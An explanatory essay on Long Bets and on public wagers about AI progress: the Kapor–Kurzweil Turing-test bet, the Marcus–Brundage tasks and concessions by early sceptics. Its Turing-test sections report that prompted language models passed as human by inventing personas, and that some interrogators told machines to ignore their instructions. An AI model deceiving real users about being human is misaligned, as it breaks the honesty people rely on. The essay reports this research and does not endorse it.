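# Long Bets as a model for holding AI forecasters publicly accountable

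## What Long Bets is and how a bet on it works

The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit devoted to very long-term thinking, runs Long Bets, a public register of long-range predictions and wagers. People publish predictions there under their real names and give their reasons. Anyone who disagrees can offer to bet, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity. The register's first bet is on whether, by 2029, a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence have since made similar wagers, on the site and elsewhere, to hold one another to their forecasts.

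### The complaint about cheap talk

Stewart Brand, who founded the early online community the Well, and Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, started Long Bets in 2002. Wired published the first bets that May. In the accompanying article, *Wanna Bet?*, Baer, Baker and colleagues (2002) complained that pronouncements about the future are "usually just cheap talk, rarely revisited", and that people remember mainly the few that came true. The remedy was to stake money on predictions and keep a permanent record of them. A sceptic could answer any grandiose claim with "Would you bet on that?", and the organisation would keep track of the wager for five years or for fifty. Kelly had already tried this in 1995, in a $1,000 bet with the writer Kirkpatrick Sale about the collapse of civilisation. There was also a precedent in science, where theorists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center had kept a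 notebook of their wagers since 1985, with about 60 in it by 2002. The founders hoped that their register would in time show which sorts of question are easiest to forecast, and which sorts of people get them right.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, endorses what he calls the Bettors' Oath, a promise to bet on any public statement one makes or else retract it. He concedes that winning one bet shows little, since it may be luck, and he compares a single bet to a tennis match and a long record to a tennis ranking. By his own account on Econlib, he had won 21 bets and lost none by 2020.

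That run is striking, but its significance depends on how likely he was to win each bet. Somebody who accepts only bets that he has a 90% chance of winning will win 21 in a row about one time in nine. Such a streak shows a useful talent for finding people who are wrong and willing to bet money on it, but this is a different talent from foreseeing surprises. Caplan remarked that nothing in his record had let him foresee the pandemic.

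Money may also matter less than bettors suppose. Prediction markets, where traders buy and sell shares in possible outcomes, are the closest equivalent to Long Bets. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) rejects the claim that these markets work only because traders risk real cash. Servan-Schreiber says an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago disproved it. Old predictions also no longer need a wager to be reviewed. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a public database that uses AI to find and score tens of thousands of past predictions. It ranks Tabarrok first among individuals, and rates Caplan as even more accurate but on fewer predictions. Tabarrok advises treating the numbers with caution, because some of what the AI marks as predictions looks more like comment on current events. A bet avoids that problem because two people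 who disagree have to write down beforehand what would count as being wrong.

### One bet from start to finish

On 22 February 2011 the web developer Jeremy Keith published a prediction on Long Bets that the page carrying it would no longer be available at its original address in eleven years. His argument was based on link rot, the tendency of web links to stop leading to their original pages. The rules of Long Bets required him to choose a subject of social or scientific importance, set a period of at least two years (there is no maximum), write an argument, use his true name, get the foundation's approval and pay a $50 publication fee.

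A prediction becomes a bet only when somebody challenges it and the predictor accepts. Keith dared the audience at Webstock, a technology conference in New Zealand, to bet against him. Matt Haughey, the founder of the weblog MetaFilter, challenged him during his own talk there, as the Long Now Foundation recounted in *Long Bets Bet How Durable Are URLs*. A challenger must also supply an argument. Haughey argued that the web had matured and that his own oldest sites, nearly 13 years old, still worked at their original addresses.

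The two then needed resolution terms, the written conditions that decide who has won. Those of Keith and Haughey (2011) fit in a few lines and leave almost nothing to a judge's discretion. Haughey would win if, between 00:01 and 23:59 UTC on 22 February 2022, anyone who entered the address in a browser received a page containing the text of the prediction or was redirected to another address with the same text.

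Each man staked $500. The minimum is now $200 a side, down from $1,000 at the launch, and there is no upper limit. Both sides pay when they make the bet, and the predictor pays $50 less than the challenger because of the publication fee. The Long Now Foundation holds the stakes until the bet ends, as in escrow, but the money is legally a donation to the foundation, so it is tax-deductible immediately and neither bettor can get it back. This lets the site operate in a country that restricts private gambling. The foundation invests the stakes, keeps half of the growth to pay for the service, and adds the other half to the eventual prize.

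When the date arrives, the two bettors settle the bet themselves if both are alive and agree on who won. Otherwise the foundation decides. Keith conceded cheerfully because the page was still there. In *A Long Bet Pays Off* (2022), the Internet Archive, Haughey's charity, put the donation due to it at $1,000, which is the two stakes without any growth. The payment also depends on trust, because the foundation cannot legally bind itself to pay the charity the winner named and relies on public scrutiny instead.

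Both men thought the bet had not settled their argument. In the Long Now Foundation's *A Long Bet on Link Rot Is Resolved*, Haughey said the terms had tested the staying power of the Long Bets website, which "kind of misses the mark". The same article cites a 2021 study which found that a quarter of the links to specific pages in New York Times articles since 1998 were completely dead. So Keith was broadly right about the web, but he lost because the bet tested only the page whose owners had the most reason to keep it alive. The terms were clear, but they were not a good measure of what the two men disagreed about.

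### Odds and the break-even probability

The odds of a bet are the ratio between the two sides' stakes. They determine the break-even probability, the chance of winning at which a bettor neither gains nor loses money on average. Somebody who risks *a* dollars to win *b* dollars breaks even at *a*/(*a* + *b*). In the bet that became his twenty-first win, Caplan staked $100 against his friend Ben Haller's $50 on how far Elizabeth Warren would get in a presidential run. To expect a profit, Caplan needed a better than two-thirds chance of being right, and Haller needed a better than one-third chance.

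Long Bets does not let bettors set odds. Stakes are always equal, and every bet ends in a win or a loss. Long Bets holds that odds-making is for gamblers and that a plain result forces people to write clear terms. With equal stakes, each side needs a 50% chance of winning to break even on average, before any costs.

Because of the even-odds rule, bets leave out some information about what people believe. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance within ten years may hold an important and unusual view, but at even odds they can only sensibly bet that the event will *not* happen, on the same side as everyone who thinks it absurd. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* (Gwern Branwen, 2017) raises a related case. If a predictor thinks something is 60% likely and a reader thinks it is certain, they disagree substantially but can't bet against each other, because both would want the same side.

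### What the foundation's share does to a long bet

The 50% figure would hold if money earned no return during the bet. In *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, Jeff Kaufman (2019) asked how confident a bettor has to be for a Long Bet to send more to charity, on average, than the obvious alternative, a donor-advised fund. Money in such a fund is already committed to charity and grows until the donor picks a recipient.

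His example is a claim that there will be talking horses in ten years. A sceptic could put $1,000 into a donor-advised fund, where it would grow to about $1,967 at 7% a year. If the sceptic bets the $1,000 instead, the two stakes total $2,000 and grow by about $1,934. The foundation keeps half of that growth, and the winner's charity receives the other half plus the stakes, about $2,967. For someone certain to win, that is about 50% more than investing alone would produce.

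To generalise, let *g* be the total growth on one dollar over the life of the bet. A dollar invested alone ends as 1 + *g*. Two dollars in a bet earn 2*g*, of which half survives, so the winner's charity gets 2 + *g* and the loser's gets nothing. With a probability *p* of winning, the bet matches the alternative when *p*(2 + *g*) = 1 + *g*, which gives

*p* = (1 + *g*)/(2 + *g*).

Over ten years *g* is about 0.97 and the bettor needs 66% confidence. Over 27 years, the span of the Turing-test bet, *g* is about 5.2 and the figure is 86%. As the period lengthens, *p* creeps towards certainty. (Kaufman gives 75 years as the point at which even 99% confidence only breaks even; the formula reaches it after about 68.)

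Branwen had made a gloomier calculation two years earlier. He guessed that the foundation's cautious investments return about 3% a year, compared with 7% in the stock market. At those rates, he calculated, a bet longer than about 18 years loses money for charity even if the bettor is sure to win.

| Length of bet | Confidence needed, Kaufman's assumptions | Confidence needed, Branwen's assumptions |
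|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 53% | 54% |
| 10 years | 66% | 73% |
| 18 years | 77% | 99% |
| 27 years | 86% | no level is enough |

By Kaufman's figures, a ten-year bet makes financial sense for both sides only if one puts the probability of the event above 66% and the other puts it below 34%. For a 27-year bet, the thresholds are 86% and 14%. In milder disagreements, which probably include most of the interesting ones, the bet doesn't make financial sense for at least one side.

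All this assumes that the money would otherwise sit in a fund earning the same return, that the foundation will survive to pay out, that the bettor places no value on the foundation's own work, and that the opponent's charity has no value. In the comments on Kaufman's post, one reader objected to the last assumption, since a lost stake still goes to a cause, good or bad, and the opponent would have done something with the money anyway. Kaufman agreed that this mattered in some cases. If both bettors would have invested and donated the money regardless, and they value both charities equally, then it doesn't matter who wins, and the only effect of the ten-year bet is to move $967 to the Long Now Foundation.

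In the same discussion, a programmer who wrote the site's original software accepted the arithmetic "as far as it goes" but said nobody makes a Long Bet to maximise donations. He argued that bettors want to make a point in public, and that many probably regard the foundation's share as another gift to a cause they like. He added that no donor-advised fund would look after $1,000 for 150 years, keep a public record of the argument and judge the result.

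He is surely right about motives, but that makes it harder to infer a forecaster's confidence from a bet. If bettors value the publicity more than the stake, their confidence may be below the break-even probability. A person may sensibly take a 27-year bet for the attention at 60% confidence, or at 40%.

### The record

The programmer's main example was the investor Warren Buffett's bet that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would outperform a portfolio of funds of hedge funds from the start of 2008 to the end of 2017, after all fees and costs. Ted Seides of the firm Protege Partners took the other side. The index returned 8.5% a year, and the five funds Seides had picked returned between 0.3% and 6.5%, according to a Taiwanese retrospective by 方 (2026), *巴菲特十年前豪賭應驗*. Seides conceded early, in May 2017. The prize had grown to $2,222,278, according to *An Old (Long) Bet Comes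 Due* (2022), and the press had followed the contest on and off for ten years.

Kelly's *The Million Dollar Long Bet* presents the wager as an example of the site's "accountability mechanism" at work. But the bet has weaknesses as an advertisement for the site. Branwen found that Buffett did not let Long Bets hold the money. The original $640,000 went into a US Treasury bond and later into shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Buffett's own company, so the most famous Long Bet avoided the investment arrangement that everyone else must accept. Branwen also thinks that reporters were drawn by Buffett and the million dollars, and would have covered the bet even if it had not been on Long Bets.

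In February 2017 Branwen counted only 29 bets in fifteen years, nine of them finished, and roughly 207 outstanding predictions. Excluding Buffett's bet, the stakes then in play totalled $41,800. The Long Now Foundation's *Long Bets 02013 Update* (2013) reported rulings on bets about Russia's software industry, the miles Americans drive and the US presidential election process. Branwen had seen no complaints about a ruling, which counts in the foundation's favour. But nine results are too few to show what kinds of people forecast well, which the founders had hoped to learn. Branwen concluded that the site had never caught on, blamed the even odds, the lost investment returns and a lack of upkeep and publicity, and recommended closing it. One commenter on Kaufman's post thought this was harsh, since the project had always aimed for a few high-profile bets.

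Branwen also checked the predictions whose dates had passed, skipping the hardest cases and judging the rest generously, and found more than three times as many false as true. Most of these authors had risked no more than the $50 fee, so the tally is a better measure of published opinion than of staked bets. It suggests that a real name and a small fee are not enough to make people careful.

He then tried to take the other side and found about 41 open predictions that looked profitable to bet against, but the predictors accepted few or none of his offers. The rules allow them to refuse, since a challenge becomes a bet only if the predictor agrees to the challenger and the stakes. Another participant in the discussion of Kaufman's post complained that when a predictor refuses, the prediction stays on the site with no note that anyone had offered to bet. Wired had suggested in 2002 that readers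 could judge how much certainty a forecast inspires from its lack of challengers. But because refusals are hidden, readers cannot tell a prediction that nobody disputes from one whose author has turned down every opponent. Caplan's oath would require that author to bet or retract, but Long Bets does not.

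## The Kapor–Kurzweil bet on the Turing test by 2029

Settling the register's first bet will take days of conversation, whereas Buffett's bet could be settled from published fund returns. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, predicted that no computer or "machine intelligence" would have passed the Turing test by 2029. Ray Kurzweil, a writer on future technology who had invented a reading machine for the blind, took the other side. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

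### The two arguments

Kapor started with the breadth of the test. A judge can ask about art, personal history or relationships, and about odd connections between them. Kapor argued that people draw on bodily experience, feelings and self-awareness to answer such questions, and that a computer has none of these. Kurzweil planned to educate his machine partly by having it read scanned books. Kapor replied that most human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it from experience and never write it down. He also pointed to AI's history of over-optimism, including the 1980s boom and bust in expert systems, which were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists.

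Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion operations a second (100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections performing 200 operations a second) and expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that before 2020. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He wrote that scientists had already done this for about two dozen of its several hundred regions, and that within 20 to 25 years scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and record the connections from close up. The resulting machine would still need an education, but it could learn far faster than a child. He also thought that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence would get a machine through a properly designed test.

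In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil called the point about experience Kapor's most compelling. He answered that machines would have bodies, real or virtual, and would learn by dealing with people. He argued that whether they were truly conscious did not matter, because the test measures performance. He conceded that a machine has to invent a human past and defend it, which is harder than telling the truth, so it would have to surpass human intelligence to pass for human.

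### What the computer has to do

Alan Turing's 1950 paper left open how long the questioning should last and how expert the judge should be. Kurzweil consulted Kapor in drafting rules to fill these gaps, and later said the drafting had taken them months.

Under *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), a committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil or his nominee has one seat, Kapor or his nominee has another, and these two choose the third member. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone to represent a "middle ground" position. The committee then picks three judges and three human foils, who compete with the computer. The judges should not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours across the three judges. The computer and the foils all try to seem human and are allowed to lie about their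 lives.

The computer must then meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must call it human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank, the middle one of its three, must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two foils. Suppose the judges rank the candidates like this:

| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median |
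|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, then Judges A and B have both mistaken a person for the machine, and the computer meets the first condition. It fails the second, because its median of 2 matches only Foil 3's. But one judge's ordering of two neighbouring candidates can decide the trial. If Judge A swapped the computer with Foil 2, one place above it, the computer's median would rise to 3, Foil 2's would fall to 2, and the computer would pass.

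The ranking condition is the harder one, even for a perfect imitator. If the judges could not tell the computer from the human foils, and each ranked the four at random and named the lowest-ranked as the computer, the computer would meet the first condition 84% of the time and the second only 56%. It would therefore have only slightly more than an even chance of passing a single trial.

A session consists of at least three such trials, or 72 hours of interviews. The rules do not specify how many trials the computer has to pass, which is a serious gap. If the trials are independent, the same perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of passing at least one of three, a 59% chance of passing at least two, and an 18% chance of passing all three.

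### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling 33% of its judges in five-minute conversations, above the 30% threshold. The Daily Dot treated Kurzweil's forecast as having come true and asked whether Kapor now owed him $20,000. People around the world congratulated Kurzweil.

Kurzweil turned them down because the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old boy whose first language was not English, which he considered a restriction on the conversation, and because five minutes was short enough for it to fool naive judges. When he tried the program himself, it also lost track of what he had told it and repeated itself word for word. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) made the simpler point that this was not the test the two men had proposed.

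Kurzweil behaved well in refusing the congratulations, though he gave up little, since the rules did not entitle him to the money. The written terms made his refusal easy to justify. A forecaster who had made only a vague prediction could have accepted the congratulations, and nobody could have shown that he was wrong to do so.

### Language models in shorter tests

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen produced a much stronger result in 2025. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports 1,023 games played by 284 people, some of them undergraduates and the rest paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with one person and one machine for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person.

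Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of games when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% with the same instructions. Without that persona, the two models won only 36% and 38%, respectively. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, so the interrogators were not simply guessing.

Critics could object that five minutes is too short, so the researchers ran another 396 games of exactly 15 minutes. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The fall from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% is hard to interpret because the model changed as well as the time. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison, since among paid online participants it won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the 15-minute ones. That drop favors Kapor's side of the bet, but with only about 150 games of each length, it could be chance.

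The bet demands much more than either experiment:

| | Jones and Bergen | The bet |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each conversation | 5 or 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| Humans competing with the machine | 1 | 3 |
| Judges | Students and paid online participants | Three people chosen by the committee |
| Standard for a pass | Interrogators do no better than chance | Two of three judges fooled, and a median rank at least equal to two foils' |

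The choice of judges may matter as much as the time they are given. Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there is no single Turing test, only various tests like it, and borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Most of Jones and Bergen's games were fairly friendly. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of them and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The few who typed nonsense, or ordered the witness to ignore its instructions, were the most accurate. Kapor had in mind "a smart judge bent on exposing" the machine, and the committee will presumably look for judges like that, since he has a seat on it.

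Kurzweil's objections to Goostman also apply to GPT-4.5, which succeeded in five-minute chats by playing a teenager. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, to future work. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 72,191 tests and 1,916 human judges. Conversation was only one of its six tasks, which also included captioning images and associating words.

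Still, the experiments have damaged Kapor's main argument. He expected judges to catch the machine by asking about human experience, yet this was one of the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that models easily imitate experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because they have read so much about them. People had written down more of their experience than Kapor supposed, or at least enough for a model to sustain a fifteen-minute conversation. Kurzweil was right that a machine could learn much of this by reading. But even if he wins the bet, he was largely wrong about how the machine would be built, since language models learn from the statistics of text and didn't require scanning the brain from inside its capillaries.

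### Where the terms strain

The committee members, judges and foils must all be "Human", which the rules define as a biological person whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, "whether used externally" or implanted. The sensible reading is that none of them may use such help during the test. A literal reading would exclude anyone who thinks with the help of a chatbot, and by 2029 it may be hard to find nine people who qualify.

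Even on the sensible reading, the ban on machine help could affect who wins. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could pick out the human in 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, in 89%. These detectors had an advantage, since they came out after the models they were tested on and may have trained on their output. GPTZero also did badly against ELIZA (59%), which writes nothing like a modern language model. But a judge with a good detector would probably do much better than a judge without one, so the ban favours Kurzweil.

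A second difficulty is that the computer has to pretend to be a person, while companies train commercial assistants to be honest about what they are. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market about a high-quality Turing test, one trader argued that nobody would ever train an AI to lie as well as the bet requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the letter of the rules. The experiments weaken this argument, because written instructions were enough to make ordinary models deceive people. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying" and thinks the models are very good at it. But keeping up an invented life for two hours with each of three suspicious judges is harder than doing so for 15 minutes.

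Knowing too much can also give the computer away. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were especially accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. This handicap grows as AI improves, and a machine could fail in 2029 by being too quick and too well informed. The 2002 texts don't support some people's view that Kapor would betray the spirit of the bet by claiming victory on those grounds. Kapor wrote about impersonation throughout, and Kurzweil accepted in his reply that passing would take more than human intelligence.

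The rules give Kurzweil until the end of 2029 and schedule a final session during that year, although "by 2029" in the headline claim could mean before the year begins.

Kapor and Kurzweil can amend the rules together if they find them inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intent, and the committee can do so if either man is unavailable. While both are available, either can block a change. They would find it easier to agree now on what "Human" means, or on how many trials the computer must pass, than in late 2029, when each will know which reading helps him. They could also rehearse the test, since Kurzweil or any committee member may call an earlier session if they raise the money for it, although the foundation need not hold more than two sessions.

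Kapor and Kurzweil's terms match their real disagreement much more closely than Keith and Haughey's did, but settling the bet relies on the judgement of the committee and the judges.

### Status and odds

The bet is still open. When a podcast interviewer asked Kurzweil about it in March 2025, he answered that the Turing test is "not very well defined" (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript*, 2025), though he had spent months defining one. He expected about five years in which some people would claim a pass and others would doubt it, and thought this period had begun. He said that by 2029 everyone would believe AI had passed. This is a forecast about opinion, and it could come true without a computer meeting the bet's two conditions.

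Kurzweil's recollections of other people's forecasts also show why a written record is useful. In 2014 he said that AI experts at a Stanford conference around the turn of the century had expected a machine to pass the Turing test in hundreds of years, if ever. In 2025 he remembered their consensus as 100 years.

Kapor and the Long Now Foundation seem to have made no public comment on the bet in 2025 or 2026. In 2022, Kelly offered to host a second AI bet alongside it, as Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) reported.

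Forecasters disagree about who will win. On Metaculus, which combines many people's forecasts, Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* stood at 85% in October 2025, with 525 forecasters. The probability was much lower on Manifold, where traders stake play money. Its main market on the bet's version of the test stood at 52% in November 2025, according to Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, and at 54% in June 2026, with 985 traders, according to *Manifold Creator*, the page of the market's creator, Reeves.

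Some of these questions could resolve differently if Kapor conceded before any computer had taken the test. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which stood at 60% in July 2025, resolves to yes only if the foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, so a concession could be enough. It might not be enough for the main market, which is about whether an AI passes.

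But wording probably explains little of the gap between the two sites, because in November 2025 a Manifold market with the same title as the Metaculus question stood at 55%. Differences in who is forecasting and how hard they expect the test to be may matter more. On a separate Metaculus question, the median forecast for the first AI to pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test was May 2029. That implies a chance slightly above one half by the end of 2029, close to Manifold's figure. The forecasters at 85% may expect the committee to run an easier test.

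Neither site's number is purely a forecast of AI progress. Someone certain of what AI will be able to do in 2029 could still be unsure who will win this bet, because the result also depends on whom the committee picks as judges, who supplies a computer that will lie about being human, and how many trials it has to pass.

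## Bets on how fast AI will advance

The second AI bet Kelly offered to host in 2022 was a challenge to Elon Musk. In late May, Musk predicted on Twitter that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, would probably arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested using Long Bets.

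### Marcus's offers to Musk

Marcus thought the term AGI was too vague to bet on. In its place, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, listed five tasks that he had worked out with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them in 2029:

- watch a film and explain what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives;
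- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary-language description or by talking to a non-expert;
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, others joined, and the pool reached $500,000 within days. Musk did not take up the bet. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) argued that Musk should either accept the bet or admit that his forecasts were hunches.

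Musk's silence is weak evidence of that. The sum was trivial to him, as Wadhwa and Marcus conceded, and the bet later looked like a good one for his side. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of the five tasks before 2030. Marcus also added a condition in June 2024 that a single system must do all three tasks. He called this a clarification, but if Musk had accepted in 2022, the two would probably have had to argue about it.

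In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus disputed this on X, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the bet to $10 million, as Marcus recounted in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not accept this bet either. He would probably have lost it. By December 2025 he was suggesting 2026 as a possible date for AGI, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025).

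### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
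| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

They left out cooking and other physical tasks because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics and neither man wanted the result to depend on advances in hardware.

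Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, odds that Long Bets would not have allowed. Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even on average. Marcus can expect a profit if he believes Brundage's chance is any lower, even 85%, so the terms include a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The 54 people forecasting the bet on Metaculus in January 2025 gave Brundage a 17% chance. If they were right, he would lose about $16,000 on average.

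However, each man has pledged to donate his full stake whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities. Suppose Brundage thinks Marcus's charity does four-fifths as much good per dollar as his own. Losing would then cost him the equivalent of $4,000, and winning would gain him $400. The break-even probability is still 91%, but the penalty for overconfidence is much smaller and consists mostly of embarrassment.

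Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of the ten tasks. If the tasks were independent and equally difficult, AI would need about an 89% chance of succeeding at each for him to break even. But their difficulty varies, and prize-calibre books and screenplays look the furthest off. A forecaster's August 2026 review of her own predictions, *hurtling through 2026*, judged that AI clearly could not yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as the best human ones. If AI fails at both books and screenplays, it must succeed at all eight other tasks for Brundage to win.

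The code task may also be harder than it looks, because the bet requires reliable, bug-free code. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at some software projects that would take a person years. But it expects AI to succeed 90% of the time only at projects that would take a person hours or days.

AI has advanced most surprisingly in scientific discovery. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won* (Wright, 2026) quotes a New York University mathematician as declaring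 that "the game is up". There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to decide whether a proof counts as a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery, and whether people contributed little enough to it.

Marcus and Brundage will choose the judges together and have given them broad discretion. The judges must count a task as achieved if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. This protects Brundage if a task has no commercial value, but the judges may have to decide whether AI could write a novel that it has not written. The terms of the proof task are much stricter because the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the original version. The AI must now convert 20 papers out of 20, and the papers may rely only on results that are in existing libraries of computer-checked mathematics or that can be connected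 to them with a limited amount of further reading.

The two men agree that completing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of AGI. Completing only seven would not be good evidence against it, since few people could win a Pulitzer, let alone a Nobel as well. One reader told Marcus that he had "probably got a good deal". *2025 in AI predictions* records another forecast by Marcus, that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. No ruling on the bet is due until after the end of 2027, and neither man seems to have conceded.

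### Sceptics who conceded early

Other sceptics have given up long before their deadlines. In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this greatly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones:

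- over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam;
- over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator;
- over 80% on the hardest programming problems in a test called APPS;
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a training run using $1 billion of hardware or more than 10^30 calculations;
- a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away at about human speed;
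- Tesla cars that made less than one major driving mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the start of 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the start of 2030.

At those odds, Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose it, so the offer was not a forecast of slow progress. Several commenters objected that somebody who puts a 30% chance on dangerous AI can't necessarily accept a bet that requires 75% confidence. Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be that close should think them much more likely. His argument was the stronger one, because those betting on fast progress needed only two of the seven milestones and could win without the robot or the cars.

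Then scores on the MATH benchmark jumped. Barnett had seen only problems that other people had selected. When he downloaded the full set, he found that many were routine. He lowered his estimate of his chances of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, the break-even probabilities for each. He conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

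In a retrospective, Barnett called the bet "really bad in hindsight" and found weaknesses in nearly every milestone. He noted that random guessing earns 25% on MMLU and that programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. Training compute had been doubling every six months, and another three and a half years of that growth would easily meet the training-run milestone. He still thought they had been right about the robot milestone.

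One commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the forecast he had bet against. He refused because he saw a large gap between passing tests and transforming the world, which he attributed mostly to regulation, war and other delays. His median date for AI to transform human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. His reply was reasonable, since people on both sides could have expected the test scores. The bet also gave him a reason to read the test questions.

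By March 2025 Besiroglu was betting on fast progress. He staked $250 that by 2030 AI would, on its own, produce number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals. Litt, the University of Toronto mathematician who had objected to Marcus and Brundage's proof task, staked $750 against him and was also the judge. At those stakes, Litt needed a 75% chance of winning to break even on average.

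Litt conceded in early August 2026, days after OpenAI announced that a new model had solved ten open problems. He said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that AI had not yet met the condition, but that he expected it to very soon. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, as a human expert might, but the models were good at a narrow range of mathematics and made up for missing human skills with superhuman knowledge. The abilities they lacked in 2025 had proved unnecessary or easier to acquire than he expected.

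The concession is credible because Litt could have waited more than three years and then judged the bet himself. But it cost him only $750, a small amount to pay for a reputation for honesty. Nobody knows whether a sceptic with $200,000 at stake would concede as quickly.

### A bet on economic growth

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three other people agreed to bet on whether AI would produce explosive economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, under which an official statistic determines who wins.

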